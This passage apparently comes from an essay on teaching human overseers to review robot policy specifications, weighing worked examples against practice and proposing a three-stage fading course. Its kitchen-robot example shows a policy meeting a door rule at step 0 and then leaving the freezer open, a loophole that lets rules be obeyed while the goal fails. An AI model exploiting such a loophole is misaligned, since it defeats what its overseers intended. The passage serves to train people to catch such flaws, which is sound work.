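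Explaining also takes time. In one study, people who had to explain spent about 75 minutes on the lesson, compared with 45 for those who did not. However, the benefits of explaining were not significantly smaller in studies that gave both groups the same amount of time.

In three studies, learners who explained correct answers learned procedures better than those who explained their own reasoning before hearing whether it was right. If this applies to policy review, overseers should see the correct verdict before they explain it, because otherwise they may spend time justifying a mistake.

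### What kind of novice is an overseer?

Policy review seems complicated enough for beginners to need worked examples. For the hospital robot, a reviewer has to keep track of seven things: two places, two deadlines, the robot's position, whether it is carrying medicine, and the order of its visits. That is close to the eight in the light-bulb problem. The count is only a rough guide, because anyone who has learned to see some of these things as a single pattern has fewer to keep track of.

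The circuit experiment is the head-to-head comparison closest to overseers' work, because its students were learning to find faults. It offers some support for starting overseers with worked examples. But a faulty circuit, like a faulty program, usually gives a visible sign of trouble, which a policy reviewer doesn't get.

Worked examples should also help overseers break the habit of looking for trajectories that win. Beginners may not realise that their task is to search for a losing trajectory if they haven't seen it done. Studying a few complete searches would make the goal clear, probably faster than trial and error would.

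The case for practice is that overseers must eventually choose their own checks and decide when they have searched enough. If expertise reversal applies to policy review, worked examples will also become less useful as overseers improve.

Overseers can be experts in one part of the job and novices in another. According to Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, whether a teaching technique works depends on what learners know about the specific subject. Someone who has never seen "always" and "eventually" written as formulas is a novice at the notation. A formal methods expert can read the formulas but may never have searched for ways a policy could obey every rule and still cause harm.

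The 2023 experiment by Siu and colleagues fits this distinction, because people familiar with formal methods were not clearly less inclined to approve flawed specifications. The group was small, but the result suggests that experts in formal methods should skip the lessons on notation and still study the examples of searching for a flaw. A lawyer who is used to finding loopholes might need only the lessons on notation.

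A short test at the start could place overseers better than their job titles would. They could explain what a formula means in one part and, in another, find a losing trajectory for a specification written in plain English.

### A course that fades from examples to practice

These inferences suggest a course in three stages:

| Stage | What learners do | Who took part in the supporting research |
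|---|---|---|
| Studied flaws | Read complete reviews of flawed specifications and their corrected versions | Mostly school and university students |
| Partly completed searches | Finish reviews in which some steps are missing | Mostly school and university students |
| Mixed unaided cases | Judge flawed and sound specifications alone, then read an explanation of the verdict | Mostly students, but also family doctors answering repeated questions |

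The worked examples would include reviews like the one of the hospital robot, each followed by a corrected specification that withstands the same attack. However, comparing the flawed and corrected specifications may not be enough to show learners which differences matter. In the experiment by Loibl and colleagues, showing students contrasting cases while they tried to solve a problem did not improve their test results.

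The partly completed searches would use new cases. For example, a kitchen robot has to take a box from a freezer to the counter by step 20, and the freezer door must be shut at step 30. The door is shut at the start. The specification is:

F[0,20] (box on the counter) **and** F[0,30] (freezer door shut)

The learner receives most of the review:

| Step of the review | What the learner sees |
|---|---|
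| Write down what success requires | The box is on the counter by step 20, and the door is shut at step 30 |
| Find the rule that enforces each part | One rule forces the delivery, and the other forces the door to be shut at some step from 0 to 30 |
| Name an assumption to attack | The robot will shut the door after it takes the box |
| Build a trajectory that breaks the assumption | Left blank |

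The solution is that the robot has already met the door rule at step 0, before it moves, so it can open the freezer, deliver the box at step 12 and leave the door open for the rest of the time.

The next case would also leave the assumption blank, and the one after that would leave out the rules as well. With adaptive fading, learners would move on when they completed the missing steps correctly. Someone who knew the notation would soon stop seeing explanations of the rules but might need help with the assumptions for longer.

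Some of the partly completed searches should involve sound specifications. Otherwise, the learner could infer from the blank space for a losing trajectory that one exists, a clue that real policies don't provide. The freezer specification becomes sound if its door rule changes to G[20,30] (freezer door shut), because the door must then be shut throughout the last ten steps. The learner would have to recognise that the earlier attack fails and identify the rule that blocks it.

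In the last stage, learners would face a mix of sound specifications and specifications with different kinds of flaw, with nothing filled in. They would give a verdict and a confidence rating before seeing the answer. An explanation would then show the losing trajectory or, for a sound specification, why every permitted trajectory succeeds. Learners could put the reason in their own words then, when they would no longer be defending a wrong verdict.

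A teacher who favours productive failure could have learners review one flawed specification before any lesson. The teacher would then collect their winning trajectories and show them the losing one they had all missed. This might take ten minutes and could convince learners that they need to learn a different way of searching. The research on beginners gives a reason to keep the attempt short.

The evidence for starting with worked examples and then fading them, by gradually leaving out steps for the learner to fill in, comes almost entirely from people learning subjects such as mathematics and science. Some evidence from working doctors supports practice on unaided cases, but they were answering medical questions rather than looking for flaws in a set of rules. Using fading to teach the search for a losing trajectory goes even further beyond the evidence, because a missing line in a maths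 solution usually has a definite answer, while in a policy there may be no flaw to find.
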